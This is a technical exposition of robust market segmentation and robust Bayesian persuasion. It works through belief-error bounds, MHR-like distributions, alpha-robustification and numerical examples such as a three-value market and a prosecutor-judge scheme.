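The tilt weight is ε_I/T rather than ε_I because each type makes up only 1/T of the market. If every segment replaced a share ε_I of its buyers with the same type, demand for that type would rise by a factor of 1 + T · ε_I, and shrinking the segments by a factor of 1 − ε_I would not offset this increase when there are many types. But a smaller tilt needs a type with a stronger preference for the intended price, so the required gap, ε_S · T/ε_I, grows with the number of types.

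The original segments now have a total weight of 1 − ε_I, so the new segments contain the remaining share ε_I of all buyers. The seller charges whatever price seems best for each type, and the designer does not try to control it.

In their proof outline, Cummings and colleagues balance the numbers another way. They picture each segment's mix of types as a point in a simplex, a higher-dimensional version of a triangle, with one corner for each type. The weighted average of the segments must be at the centre because the types are equally common. Tilting moves each segment a little towards a corner, which may move the average about ε_I/T away from the centre. One extra segment on the opposite edge can pull it back. Every point on the edge is at least about 1/T from the centre, so the extra segment needs a weight of only about ε_I. The designer then scales all the weights to add up to 1. The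 formal algorithm instead uses one extra segment per type because the weights are easier to write down.

### Why the new segmentation is nearly as good

The three conditions keep each segment close to its original form and limit how many sales a mistaken seller can lose. Cummings and colleagues show that, as a result, welfare falls by at most a constant times ε_I, written O(ε_I), and revenue changes by at most O(ε_I), whichever near-optimal price the seller chooses in each segment.

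To bound the welfare loss, the proof first considers a single segment that isn't exempt. By the robustness condition, the seller's price loses at most ε_I of the sales that the intended price would have made in the new mix. Each sale is worth at most 1, so this lowers welfare by at most ε_I. By the mix condition, moving from the original mix to the new one lowers it by at most another ε_I. Across the whole market, reducing the segments' weights and ignoring the exempt segments each subtract at most ε_I, and the added segments can't reduce welfare. Welfare is therefore at most 4ε_I lower than in the original segmentation with a seller who always charges the intended price.

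The lower bound on revenue holds without the robustness condition. In the new mix, the seller's price earns at most ε_S less than the intended price, which earns almost the same there as in the original.

The designer also needs an upper bound on revenue, because consumer surplus is welfare minus revenue. If revenue could rise sharply while welfare stayed the same, buyers would lose. For a designer who puts weight λ on revenue and 1 − λ on consumer surplus, the objective is

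λ · Revenue + (1 − λ) · Consumer surplus = (1 − λ) · Welfare + (2λ − 1) · Revenue.

When λ is below 1/2, extra revenue counts against the designer, but revenue can't rise much. In the original mix, the seller's price could not have earned more than p*, and it earns almost the same in the new mix. The exempt segments and the added segments contribute at most ε_I each. This part of the proof also uses two details of the algorithm that are not among the three conditions: exempt segments keep their original mix, and every original segment shrinks by the same factor.

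Summing these maximum losses shows that revenue rises by at most 3ε_I, so consumer surplus falls by at most 7ε_I. The constants are rough, and the real loss can be far smaller, as in the plateau segment above.

### Repairing the three-value market

The market in which buyers are equally likely to value the good at 1, 2 or 3 is small enough that its segmentation can be repaired by hand. Segments A, B and C give buyers a surplus of 2/3 if the seller's beliefs are exact, but nothing if the seller is slightly too optimistic. The illustrative repair below tilts the segments as Cummings and colleagues do, but places leftover buyers more efficiently than their general algorithm does.

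The intended price in A is 1, so the designer tilts A towards type 1, whose buyers pay 1 but nothing more. The intended price in B is 2, so the designer tilts B towards type 2. C already contains only type 2. With a tilt weight of α, the shares of values 1, 2 and 3 become

- A: (1 + α)/2, (1 − α)/6 and (1 − α)/3
- B: 0, (1 + 2α)/3 and 2(1 − α)/3.

In A, a price of 1 still earns 1, while prices of 2 and 3 now earn 1 − α. In B, a price of 2 earns 2 and a price of 3 earns 2(1 − α).

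To set the weights, the designer can follow what Bergemann and colleagues call a greedy algorithm, which fills one segment until some value runs out and then moves on to the next. The designer fills A first, which uses all the value-1 buyers, a third of the market. These buyers make up (1 + α)/2 of A, so A's weight is 2/(3(1 + α)). B then takes all the remaining value-3 buyers, so its weight is (1 + 5α)/(6(1 − α²)). The remaining value-2 buyers go into C, whose weight is (1 − 3α)(1 + 2α)/(6(1 − α²)), which is positive as long as α is below 1/3. At α = 0, the weights are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, as before.

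All the value-1 buyers were already in A, so the designer can raise their share of A only by taking some of the other buyers out.

If the seller charges the intended prices, everyone buys and welfare is 2. The seller earns 1 from each buyer in A and 2 from everyone else. Revenue is therefore 2 minus the weight of A, and consumer surplus equals the weight of A:

Consumer surplus = 2/(3(1 + α)).

How large must α be? Suppose the seller knows that values are 1, 2 or 3 but may misjudge any type's quantile at any price by up to ε. In A, the seller always expects to earn 1 from a price of 1, because nobody values the good at less. The most tempting alternative is a price of 3. The seller can overestimate its quantile by up to ε for types 1 and 2, which make up (2 + α)/3 of the segment. It can't overestimate it for type 3, because those buyers already buy with certainty. The seller therefore expects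 a price of 3 to earn at most

3 · [(1 − α)/3 + ε · (2 + α)/3] = 1 − α + ε · (2 + α).

This is below 1 exactly when α is greater than 2ε/(1 − ε). Any such α also rules out a price of 2, because the seller would then expect at most 1 − α + ε(1 + α).

In B, the worst error is to believe that a fraction ε of type-2 buyers have value 1 and another fraction ε have value 3, which makes a price of 2 look worse and a price of 3 look better. The seller still charges 2 if α is greater than 5ε/(6 − 10ε), a lower threshold than for A. In C, a price of 2 earns twice as much as a price of 1, and a price of 3 earns nothing, so small errors don't change the seller's choice. The segmentation therefore withstands every belief error of size ε for any α between 2ε/(1 − ε) and 1/3, provided ε is below 1/7.

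With ε = 0.01, the threshold is about 0.0202, so α = 0.021 is enough:

| Segment | Weight | Shares of values 1, 2, 3 | Intended price | Revenue | Revenue of next best price | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.653 | 0.511, 0.163, 0.326 | 1 | 1 | 0.979 | 0.816 |
| B | 0.184 | 0, 0.347, 0.653 | 2 | 2 | 1.958 | 0.653 |
| C | 0.163 | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Whole market | 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | | 1.347 | | 0.653 |

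The seller who wrongly thinks that 1 percent of type-1 and type-2 buyers have value 3 now expects about 0.999 from a price of 3 in A, so he charges 1. Consumer surplus is 0.653 instead of zero. This is about 0.014 less than the original segmentation gives under exact beliefs.

That 0.014 goes to the seller. Everyone still buys, so the repair doesn't reduce welfare, but the seller's revenue rises from 1.333 to 1.347.

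Larger errors require more protection. At the threshold value of α, consumer surplus is 2(1 − ε)/(3(1 + ε)), and the designer can get as close to this as desired:

| Size of belief error ε | Threshold for α | Consumer surplus after the repair | Without the repair, in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.665 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.653 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.105 | 0.603 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.222 | 0.545 | 0 |

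Even with errors of 10 percentage points, buyers do better than the 1/3 they would get without segmentation.

### What the general algorithm would cost here

The general algorithm puts leftover buyers into segments of their own type. In this market, a buyer's type reveals exactly what the buyer would pay, so the seller charges these buyers their full value and they get no surplus. With three types, a tilt weight of α = 0.021 corresponds to ε_I = 0.063, so 6.3 percent of buyers are in these segments. Consumer surplus is (2/3)(1 − 3α)(1 − α), or about 0.612, compared with 0.653 under the alternative placement.

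A designer who relied on the general bound for mistaken sellers would also use a larger tilt. Under that bound, a seller with belief errors of 0.01 can lose up to 0.02 of revenue when the highest value is 1, or up to 0.06 when it is 3. The margin in A equals α, so α would have to exceed 0.06. This is about three times what the direct calculation requires, because the general bound covers errors that can't occur here, such as doubting that a price of 1 sells to everyone. With α at 0.06 and the general placement of leftovers, consumer surplus would be about 0.51.

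Tilting towards a single type doesn't preserve the most consumer surplus either, even with the economical placement. For errors of 0.01, the designer could instead make the cheap segment 50.6 percent value-1 buyers, 16.9 percent value-2 buyers and 32.5 percent value-3 buyers, and put everyone else in a second segment with a price of 2. The seller would still charge the intended prices, and consumer surplus would be about 0.659. But the designer can apply the tilt to any number of types and prices without working out a special mix for each segment.

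B didn't need a tilt, because B and C have the same intended price and the designer can merge them. Merging the original B and C gives a segment in which two-thirds of buyers have value 2 and one-third have value 3. A price of 2 earns 2 per buyer in this segment, while a price of 3 earns 1. The merge therefore removes the tie in B without changing the intended price, and buyers get a surplus of 1/9 instead of nothing when the seller is over-optimistic.

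However, merging segments can't make A robust. In any segmentation that maximizes buyers' surplus, the seller earns no more in total than by charging the old monopoly price everywhere. Each segment's intended price must therefore earn exactly as much as the old monopoly price would earn there. If the two prices differ, the seller is indifferent between them, no matter how the designer merges the segments.

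In an example from Bergemann and colleagues, the values 1 to 5 are equally common and the monopoly price is 3. They merge the segments of an optimal segmentation until there is one for each price. In the segment with an intended price of 2, prices of 2, 3 and 4 all earn 2. But in the segment with an intended price of 3, that price earns 3 and the next best earns only 2.

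## When does a robust segmentation close to the optimum exist?

The tilt works only if buyers of some type clearly favour the intended price. Cummings and colleagues give an example with no such buyers. A fraction 0.5 + δ of buyers value a good at 1 and the rest value it at 2, for some small δ > 0. There is only one type, so the designer can't tell buyers apart. A price of 1 earns 1 per buyer and a price of 2 earns 1 − 2δ. The seller should charge 1, which gives buyers an average surplus of 0.5 − δ. But a seller who overestimates the share of value-2 buyers by more than δ charges 2, and buyers get no surplus.

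Segmentation can't help here. With a single type, the designer can't tell which buyers have value 2, so every segment it could form has the same mix of values as the whole market. In the similar market where 49 percent of buyers have value 1 and the designer sees each buyer's value, the designer can widen the seller's margin by keeping some value-2 buyers out of the low-price segment.

Suppose δ is 0.001 and the seller sets the price from a random sample of past buyers. With a sample of 10,000, value 2 outnumbers value 1 about 42 percent of the time, and the seller then charges 2. With a sample of a million, this happens about 2 percent of the time. In general, the seller needs a sample that is large relative to 1/δ² to make this unlikely. A better statistical method wouldn't change that. *Making the Most of Your Samples* (Huang, Mansour and Roughgarden, 2014) cites the standard result that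 no method can reliably tell a coin that lands heads with probability 0.5 − δ from one with probability 0.5 + δ in fewer than about 1/δ² tosses.

For any fixed sample size, some markets have a δ so small that the seller still charges the wrong price almost half the time. More generally, Cummings and colleagues prove that no algorithm can bring the designer's loss close to zero with a bounded number of samples if a type's value distribution may have several monopoly prices whose social welfare differs by at least a fixed amount.

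In the example, values are bounded and their distribution is regular, as research on how sellers learn prices usually assumes. For a continuous distribution, regularity means that revenue is a concave function of quantile, a property that *Pricing Query Complexity of Multiplicative Revenue Approximation* (2026) uses in the seller's learning problem. These assumptions are enough for a seller, who loses only 2δ by charging the wrong price, but not for a designer who cares about buyers, because the same mistake eliminates the entire consumer surplus.

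### MHR-like distributions

To get a positive result, Cummings and colleagues restrict the value distribution of each type. It is harmless for neighbouring prices to earn nearly the same revenue, so they require only that the revenue curve have one peak and no wide plateau. Any price that earns nearly the maximum then sells to nearly the same share of buyers as the revenue-maximising price.

Continuous distributions with a monotone hazard rate (MHR) have this shape. The hazard rate at a value v is the density of buyers at v divided by the share of buyers whose value is at least v. It measures how quickly a seller loses the remaining customers as the price rises past v. A distribution is MHR if this rate never falls as v increases. Uniform and exponential distributions are examples.

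Sellers in this model choose from a finite list of prices, so Cummings and colleagues need a discrete counterpart. They call a discrete distribution MHR-like if it has four properties:

1. Concavity: the graph of revenue against quantile is concave.
2. Strong concavity near the monopoly price: if the monopoly price p* has quantile q* and another price p′ has quantile q′, then Rev(p′) ≤ [1 − ¼(q* − q′)²] · Rev(p*).
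3. Large monopoly sale probability: the monopoly price sells with probability at least 1/e, or about 37 percent.
4. Small gap between revenue and welfare: monopoly revenue is at least 1/e of buyers' average value.

Under strong concavity, a price that sells to a share of buyers 50 percentage points smaller than the monopoly price does earns at least 6.25 percent less. The constants come from continuous MHR distributions, but other positive constants would also work. The exponential distribution satisfies the last two bounds with equality, since its monopoly price sells with probability 1/e and earns 1/e of the average value.

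Huang and colleagues proved the strong concavity formula for continuous MHR distributions. Let v(q) be the price with quantile q, so revenue is R(q) = q · v(q). The slope of the revenue curve at q equals v(q) minus the reciprocal of the hazard rate at v(q). Because the hazard rate never falls as the price rises, a change in price changes the slope by at least as much.

At the peak, the slope is zero, the price is v* and the quantile is q*. Revenue at a larger quantile q can't exceed the peak, so the price there is at most v* · q*/q. This is at least v* · (q − q*)/q below v*, so the slope is at most −v* · (q − q*)/q. The curve therefore gets steeper with distance from the peak, and adding up the slopes shows that the revenue loss grows at least with the square of that distance. A similar argument covers smaller quantiles. Huang and colleagues used the formula to show that few distinct prices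 can earn close to the monopoly revenue, which reduces the amount of data a seller needs.

An older definition of discrete MHR distributions, from 1963, copies the hazard-rate formula directly and allows the kind of tie that makes a guarantee impossible. The discrete hazard rate at a value is the share of buyers with exactly that value among those whose value is at least as high. If buyers are equally likely to value a good at 1/2 or 1, this rate rises from 1/2 at the lower value to 1 at the higher one, so the distribution meets the older definition. But prices of 1/2 and 1 both earn revenue of 1/2, while welfare is 3/4 at the first price and 1/2 at the second.

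Strong concavity rules this tie out, because the higher price sells to half as many buyers and would have to earn at least 1/16 less. It also rules out near-ties. If a type's buyers have values of 1 or 2, it excludes any distribution in which between about 47.1 and 53.6 percent of them have value 1. Just above this range, a price of 1 earns 1 and a price of 2 earns about 0.93, so the seller would have to overestimate the share of value-2 buyers by more than 3.5 percentage points before charging 2.

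### What the designer must observe

A distribution concentrated on a single value is MHR-like. If every buyer of a type values the good at v, a seller who charges v sells to all of them and collects their full value, while a seller who charges more earns nothing. The condition therefore always holds in the theory of Bergemann and colleagues, where the designer knows each buyer's exact value.

The condition restricts only the groups that the designer can tell apart. It places no restriction on the market as a whole, because any distribution of values is a mixture of single values. The market can therefore have long plateaus or exact ties between very different prices.

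For example, in the one-type market with δ = 0.001, a designer who could see each buyer's value could leave a few value-2 buyers out of the cheap segment. Consumer surplus would then be 0.49 even if the seller misjudged either type's sale probabilities by a percentage point. When the designer sees only one type, the same error can reduce consumer surplus from 0.499 to zero.

Many noisier types are also MHR-like. In the three-value market with noisy types, all three types are MHR-like if 80 percent of each type's buyers have the value that the type indicates. At 50 percent, type 1 is no longer MHR-like, because the seller earns the same revenue from it at a price of 1 as at a price of 2.

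The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A type with an exact tie between a low and a high price does no harm in a segment if the designer can add enough buyers of another type who will pay only the low price.

### Why a suitable type must exist

To repair a segment, the designer needs a type from which the intended price p* out-earns every price to be ruled out by more than the required gap of ε_S · T/ε_I. Cummings and colleagues prove that such a type exists if every type is MHR-like, the segment's buyers have an average value of at least ε_I, and ε_I is large enough relative to ε_S.

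Adding the type with the lowest monopoly price may not help. For example, suppose a segment has an intended price of 0.1, with low-value buyers who would pay 0.1 and a few others who would pay 1. If the market also has a type whose buyers all value the good at 0.05, that type has the lowest monopoly price. But its buyers won't pay 0.1 or 1, so adding them to the segment gives the seller no extra reason to prefer 0.1.

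Cummings and colleagues instead argue by contradiction. They show that if no type qualified, some type would have a revenue curve with a high, wide plateau, which is impossible for MHR-like distributions.

Let g be the required gap and p̄ the lowest price the designer needs to rule out. Each type's revenue curve is concave, so if a type's revenue falls by more than g between p* and p̄, it is even lower at prices above p̄, and the type qualifies. If no type qualifies, every type's revenue at p̄ is at most g below its revenue at p*. By concavity, the same is true at every price between p* and p̄.

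These prices can't earn much more than p* from most buyers either. p* is the monopoly price for the whole segment, so no other price earns more on average. Suppose one of these prices earns at least d more than p* from types that make up a share s of the segment. It earns at most g less from the others, so its average advantage is at least s · d − g. That advantage can't be positive, so s is at most g/d.

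The proof has to cover all the prices between p* and p̄ at once. By concavity, a type that earns much more at one of these prices than at p* must also earn somewhat more at the prices in between, so covering up to V prices adds a factor of about log V rather than V. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the proof can set d = g · T/ε_I = ε_S · T²/ε_I². Types whose revenue at one of these prices exceeds their revenue at p* by more than d then make up only a small multiple of ε_I/T of the segment.

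The plateau must also be high for some type. The segment's average value is at least ε_I, so at least one of the T types contributes ε_I/T or more of it. Monopoly revenue from an MHR-like type is at least 1/e of the type's average value. Charging that type's monopoly price to the whole segment therefore earns at least ε_I/(eT), and so does charging p*, because it is the segment's best price.

Each type yields revenue of at most 1, so for the average to reach ε_I/(eT), types that yield at least ε_I/(2eT) at p* must make up at least ε_I/(2eT) of the segment. With suitable constants, this share is larger than the share of types whose revenue rises far above its level at p*. So at least one type has revenue that is high at p* and almost level from there to p̄.

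This plateau spans a quantile range of at least about ε_I²/T. In the segment, the seller reaches at least ε_I fewer buyers at p̄ than at p* but earns almost as much, so p̄ must be higher than p* by a factor of at least about 1 + ε_I. The chosen type also yields nearly the same revenue at both prices, so its quantile must be lower at p̄ by a similar proportion. Its quantile at p* is at least about ε_I/T, because revenue there is about that large and no price exceeds 1. The quantile therefore falls by at least about ε_I · ε_I/T between p* and p̄.

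The proof then uses strong concavity to show that the curve can't be that flat over that width. Suppose first that the type's own monopoly price is p* or higher. At least 1/e of its buyers would pay that monopoly price, so at least as many would pay p*. The plateau is then about ε_I wide, not just ε_I²/T. Strong concavity implies that some price from p* to p̄ earns more than p* by about (ε_I/T) · ε_I², or ε_I³/T. This gain is a contradiction if it exceeds the allowed rise of about ε_S · T²/ε_I².

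The hardest case is a type whose own monopoly price is below p*. Both p* and p̄ are then on the falling side of the peak, and p* may sell to very few of the type's buyers. The plateau may be only ε_I²/T wide, so strong concavity guarantees a fall in revenue of only about

(ε_I/T) · (ε_I²/T)² = ε_I⁵/T³.

If no type qualifies, the fall can't be greater than g. There is a contradiction if

ε_I⁵/T³ > ε_S · T/ε_I,

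which is the same as ε_I⁶ > ε_S · T⁴. Apart from constants and logarithms, the designer loss must therefore satisfy

ε_I ≥ ε_S^(1/6) · T^(2/3).

The full condition also multiplies the right side by the sixth root of log V, which is only about 1.3 for 100 possible values.

### How much the guarantee costs

The sixth root makes the guarantee very weak for realistic errors. With two types and ε_I = 0.1, ε_S can be at most 0.1⁶/2⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The figures here set the unstated constants to 1 and ignore the logarithm. If the most valuable unit of the good is worth 100 dollars, the seller's price must earn within about six millionths of a dollar of the maximum. Making the designer's loss ten times smaller requires a seller error a million times smaller, and doubling the number of types requires one 16 times smaller.

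With two types, a seller error of 0.01 gives an ε_I of about 0.74. The proven loss can be several times ε_I, and total welfare can't exceed 1 on this scale, so the guarantee is useless in this case.

The repair often works far outside this range. In the segment with values of 0.1 and 1, the designer could set ε_S at 0.002 and ε_I at 0.05 because the low-value type clearly met the required gap. For the same ε_I, the general condition would allow an ε_S of only about 10⁻⁹, roughly two million times smaller. The designer doesn't need to rely on the general condition and can instead run the algorithm to see whether it finds a suitable type in each segment.

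The three-value market is also much easier to protect than the general condition suggests. When the seller may misjudge the probability of a sale by up to ε, the repair reduces buyers' surplus by only about 4ε/3 for small ε.

This market is easier because each type has a single value. When the designer knows exact values, the obvious type to tilt towards is the one whose buyers value the good at exactly p*. They pay p* and nothing more, so every higher price earns p* less from them. The required gap is then p* > ε_S · T/ε_I, which gives

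ε_I > ε_S · T/p*.

With two types, an intended price of 0.5 and ε_I = 0.1, the designer can tolerate a seller error of almost 0.025. This is about 400,000 times the error that the general condition allows. If p* is very low, the required ε_I is larger, but it is still linear in the seller's error for any given p*.

Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, prove a linear bound for a broader class of problems that includes persuasion. They assume that for each of the receiver's actions there is some belief at which that action beats every other by at least G. If δ is small enough and the receiver always chooses an action within δ of the best one, the designer loses at most a constant times δ/G.

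This result doesn't cover every market with MHR-like types. For a seller, the assumption requires every possible price to be strictly best for some mix of types. With a single type, at most one price can be strictly best. Even when each type has a single value, a fine grid of prices makes G small, because each price beats its neighbour by only the distance between them.

Nobody seems to have published a tighter version of the sixth-root condition or a matching lower bound. The review of later research in *The Limits of Price Discrimination with a Bayesian Seller* treats the noisy-type model as a largely separate direction and mentions no improvement.

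But these four properties can give a better result than the sixth root. In the hardest case, the proof uses only the distance between p* and p̄, although both prices may also be far from the type's peak. At the type's own monopoly price, at least 1/e of its buyers buy. If very few of them buy at p*, then p* is far from the peak and the curve must be falling steeply there.

Concavity makes this precise. If q is the type's quantile at its monopoly price, q₁ at p* and q₂ at p̄, then revenue falls between p* and p̄ by at least

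¼ · (q₁ − q₂) · (q − q₂) · Rev(t, p(t)),

where p(t) is the type's monopoly price. When q₂ is small, q − q₂ is at least a constant, so the fall is at least about (ε_I²/T) · (ε_I/T), or ε_I³/T². When q₂ isn't small, the plateau is about ε_I wide and the fall is at least about ε_I³/T. The hardest case then requires only that ε_I⁴ exceed ε_S · T³. The cases where the type's monopoly price is p* or higher become the most demanding, and they require ε_I⁵ > ε_S · T³. This replaces the sixth root with a fifth root:

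ε_I ≥ ε_S^(1/5) · T^(3/5).

With two types and ε_I = 0.1, the tolerable seller error rises from about 6 × 10⁻⁸ to about 10⁻⁶, which is still tiny.

But no general guarantee can be linear. Suppose there is one type, whose buyers are equally likely to have any of 1,001 evenly spaced values up to 1. This distribution is MHR-like. A product priced at p sells with probability about 1 − p and earns about p · (1 − p), so the monopoly price is about 0.5 and consumer surplus is about 0.125.

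Now suppose the seller thinks that a price of 0.6 sells with probability 0.41 instead of 0.40, and that a price of 0.5 sells with probability 0.49 instead of 0.50. It then expects revenue of 0.246 at a price of 0.6 and 0.245 at a price of 0.5. If it is equally pessimistic about the other prices, except those just below 0.6, it charges 0.6. Consumer surplus falls to about 0.08, a loss of more than a third, while true revenue falls only from 0.25 to 0.24.

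The designer can't prevent this, because there is only one type. On a fine enough grid, a belief error of ε can raise the price by about √ε and cost buyers about √ε/2. The seller's belief error must therefore fall to a quarter of its size to halve the worst-case loss.

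## Can any persuasion scheme be made robust in the same way?

The designer repairs a segmentation by adding buyers who clearly favour the intended price. Much of the work is finding those buyers and placing the remaining ones. In persuasion problems like the prosecutor's, the designer can avoid both tasks by mixing some honest advice into the scheme.

Chen and Lin call this α-robustification. It starts from any scheme that recommends actions. With probability 1 − α, the designer follows that scheme. With probability α, the designer instead recommends whatever is best for the receiver in the true state. The receiver sees the recommendation but not which rule produced it. If a_ω is the receiver's best action in state ω, the new scheme is

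π′(a | ω) = (1 − α) · π(a | ω) + α · [a = a_ω],

where the last bracket equals 1 if a is the best action in ω and 0 otherwise. These probabilities add up to 1 in every state, so the designer has nothing to rebalance.

### Why honest advice creates a margin

Let μ_min be the prior probability of the rarest state. Let Δ be the smallest gap, in any state, between the receiver's payoffs from the best and second-best actions. Chen and Lin assume that Δ is positive and that every action is uniquely best in at least one state. Both parties' payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

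Putting π′ into the obedience condition for a recommended action a and an alternative b gives

Σ_ω μ(ω) · π′(a | ω) · [u(a, ω) − u(b, ω)]

= (1 − α) · Σ_ω μ(ω) · π(a | ω) · [u(a, ω) − u(b, ω)] + α · Σ_{ω: a_ω = a} μ(ω) · [u(a, ω) − u(b, ω)].

The term with 1 − α can't be negative, because the receiver was willing to follow the original scheme. The term with α covers only states in which a is the best action. In these states a beats b by at least Δ, and their total probability is at least μ_min, so the whole expression is at least α · μ_min · Δ. The receiver's margin is this expression divided by the probability of the recommendation, which is at most 1, so the margin after every recommendation is also at least α · μ_min · Δ.

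The new margin is at least the average of the old margin and Δ, weighted by how often each rule produces the recommendation. The repair therefore raises any margin below Δ.

The designer loses at most α, because nothing changes with probability 1 − α, and with probability α the designer's payoff, which is between 0 and 1, falls by at most 1.

Now suppose the receiver may take any action whose expected payoff is within γ of the best. If α is slightly above γ/(μ_min · Δ), the margin exceeds γ, so the recommended action is the only one the receiver might take. Whatever mistakes the receiver makes within this limit, the designer can therefore guarantee a payoff as close as desired to

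V − γ/(μ_min · Δ),

where V is the classical optimum, the most the designer could get from a receiver who makes no mistakes and breaks ties in the designer's favour. The result requires γ to be smaller than μ_min · Δ. The loss is linear in the receiver's error, whereas the general guarantee for segmentations involves a sixth root.

If the receiver's posterior gives every event a probability within ε of the correct one, then γ is 2ε. As with the seller who misjudges revenue, this is because the receiver may overrate the action it takes by ε and underrate the best one by ε.

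### Repairing the prosecutor's scheme

In the prosecutor's optimal scheme, the investigation reports innocent defendants as guilty at a rate of 3/7. α-robustification lowers this rate to (1 − α) · 3/7. A judge whose prior is 0.29 convicts after "guilty" only if the rate is at most 0.29/0.71, or about 0.408, so an α just above 0.047 is enough. The conviction rate is then 0.6 − 0.3α, or about 0.586, compared with zero without robustification.

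The theorem's guarantee is weaker. Under the original scheme, this judge's posterior after "guilty" is 0.488 instead of 0.5, so ε is 0.012 and γ is 0.024. (The repaired scheme's error is slightly smaller.) With μ_min = 0.3 and Δ = 1, the theorem requires an α of 0.08 and guarantees a conviction rate of about 0.52.

Most of the difference arises because the theorem subtracts the full α from the designer's payoff. Honest advice still leads to conviction for 30 percent of defendants, so the prosecutor loses only 0.3α. Even with α at 0.08, the conviction rate would be 0.576. The theorem also overstates the α that the prosecutor needs, because the proof treats the probability of a "guilty" report as 1 when it is about 0.6.

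| Judge's prior | Threshold for α | Conviction rate after the repair | Rate the theorem guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.299 | 0.005 | 0.599 | 0.592 |
| 0.29 | 0.047 | 0.586 | 0.520 |
| 0.25 | 0.222 | 0.533 | 0.183 |
| 0.20 | 0.417 | 0.475 | none |

At a prior of 0.25, the guarantee is below the 30 percent that the prosecutor gets by always revealing the truth. The repair itself still does much better than 30 percent, even at a prior of 0.20.

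No other scheme does better against these judges, because the repaired scheme already reports innocent defendants as guilty at the highest rate the judges accept. With only two states and two actions, a scheme has few ways to be inefficient.

The market with values 1, 2 and 3 shows how honest advice can waste some of the designer's payoff. The state is now the buyer's value, so honest advice is to charge that value, which leaves the buyer no surplus. When applied to segment A and the merged B and C, α-robustification gives A the same mix of buyers as a tilt weight of α/(2 − α) did. Protecting against belief errors of 0.01 required a tilt weight of about 0.021, which corresponds to an α of about 0.041. Consumer surplus is then 2(1 − α)/3, or about 0.639, compared with 0.653 from the repair by hand and 0.612 from the general algorithm for segmentations.

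A designer with a computer doesn't have to settle for this mixture. Requiring a margin of γ turns the obedience condition into

Σ_ω μ(ω) · π(a | ω) · [u(a, ω) − u(b, ω) − γ] ≥ 0,

which is still linear in π. The designer can therefore solve the original linear program with this condition instead. The α-robustified scheme satisfies it when α is large enough, so the program's solution is at least as good. Robustification then serves mainly as a proof that a good solution exists. The drawback that this approach has for segmentations, ruling out harmless near-ties, matters less when the receiver has a few clearly different actions, such as conviction and acquittal.

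### Can the receiver's mistakes help the designer?

A careless judge might also convict on too little evidence, and a prosecutor who expected this could report more innocent defendants as guilty. Chen and Lin show that such mistakes can raise the designer's payoff by at most γ/(μ_min · Δ), the same amount as in the lower bound.

The proof uses robustification to bound the designer's payoff from above. In any scheme where the receiver's action is always within γ of the best, each signal can be replaced with a recommendation of the action it leads to. The receiver's margin after each recommendation may then be negative, but no lower than −γ. With α = γ/(μ_min · Δ), α-robustification raises every margin to at least zero. A receiver who makes no mistakes would follow the robustified scheme, so it gives the designer at most V. Robustification changes the designer's payoff by at most α, so the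 original payoff was at most V + α.

For example, a judge who convicts even when acquittal would be better by up to 0.024 needs a posterior of only 0.488. The prosecutor can then obtain a conviction rate of 0.3/0.488, or about 0.615, which is below the bound of 0.68. Exploiting an error of this size raises the conviction rate by 0.015, but an equal error in favor of acquittal can lower it by 0.6 if the prosecutor uses the unrepaired scheme.

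### Receivers who sometimes slip

The theorem limits the receiver's mistake after every signal. Chen and Lin also allow the receiver to take any action with some small probability after each signal, which adds at most that probability to the designer's loss. This covers quantal response, where the receiver chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(λ · expected payoff), so a higher λ means fewer mistakes. With two actions and λ = 100, the receiver chooses an action whose expected payoff is within about 0.053 of the best at least 99 percent of the time.

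Lin and Chen study a looser limit, under which the receiver's shortfall is at most γ on average across all signals. The receiver might then make a mistake of size √γ with probability √γ, and the designer could lose the whole payoff each time. The designer's loss can therefore be of order √γ. Lin and Chen prove that no scheme avoids a loss of this order in an example with the same structure as the judge's problem.

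To see the difference, set γ at 0.001. If the judge's choice is within 0.001 of the best after every report, the prosecutor can secure a conviction rate of about 0.599. Now suppose only the average is limited, and let m be the judge's margin after "guilty". The investigation then produces this report with probability 0.6/(1 + m), and the judge can acquit after it with a total probability of up to 0.001/m. The conviction rate may be as low as

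0.6/(1 + m) − 0.001/m.

With a larger margin, the judge loses more from each wrongful acquittal, so fewer of them fit within the average, but there are also fewer "guilty" reports. The best compromise is a margin of about 0.043, which guarantees a conviction rate of 0.552.

### Actions that are best only under uncertainty

Chen and Lin require every action to be uniquely best in some state, which excludes compromises that are best only when the receiver is uncertain. Suppose the judge can also order a retrial, which is worth 0.7 to her whether or not the defendant is guilty. If she knew the truth, she would prefer the correct verdict, which is worth 1. But when her probability of guilt is 0.5, either verdict has an expected value of only 0.5, so a retrial is better than either by 0.2.

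Suppose the designer is a lawyer who gains 1 from a retrial and nothing from a verdict, and the prior probability of guilt is 0.2. Without further information, the judge acquits because acquittal is worth 0.8 to her. The lawyer's best scheme recommends a retrial for every guilty defendant and for 7/12 of the innocent ones. After this recommendation, the judge's posterior probability of guilt is 0.3, so acquittal and a retrial are each worth 0.7 to her. The retrial rate is 2/3.

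α-robustification does nothing for this scheme. Honest advice never includes a retrial, so it reduces the number of retrial recommendations by the same proportion for guilty and innocent defendants. The posterior remains 0.3 and the margin remains zero.

Lin and Chen solve this problem by weakening the condition to require only that the receiver have no weakly dominated action. An action is weakly dominated if another action, or a random mixture of other actions, is at least as good for the receiver in every state.

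This condition guarantees that every action is strictly best at some belief. If no mixture of other actions dominates action a, then for each mixture there is some state in which a does better. The minimax theorem for zero-sum games lets us choose the belief before the mixture, so a single belief makes a better than all the alternatives. Let G be a margin such that each action beats every other action by at least G at some belief. In the retrial example, G is 0.2.

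When the designer's payoffs lie between 0 and 1, Lin and Chen's bound on the loss is (1 + 2/μ_min) · γ/G. This bound covers many more problems than Chen and Lin's but is looser. In the original judge problem with a prior of 0.29, it guarantees a conviction rate of about 0.42, compared with 0.52 under Chen and Lin's bound.

Li and Lin use the same condition in a procedure they call static robustification. It protects a scheme that the designer computed from an estimate of the receiver's prior, and it has four steps:

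1. For each action a that the scheme recommends, choose a buffer belief η_a at which a is best by at least G.
2. Move the posterior after that recommendation a little towards the buffer belief. If the old posterior is μ_a, the new one is (1 − α) · μ_a + α · η_a. Under the estimated prior, the receiver's margin is now at least α · G.
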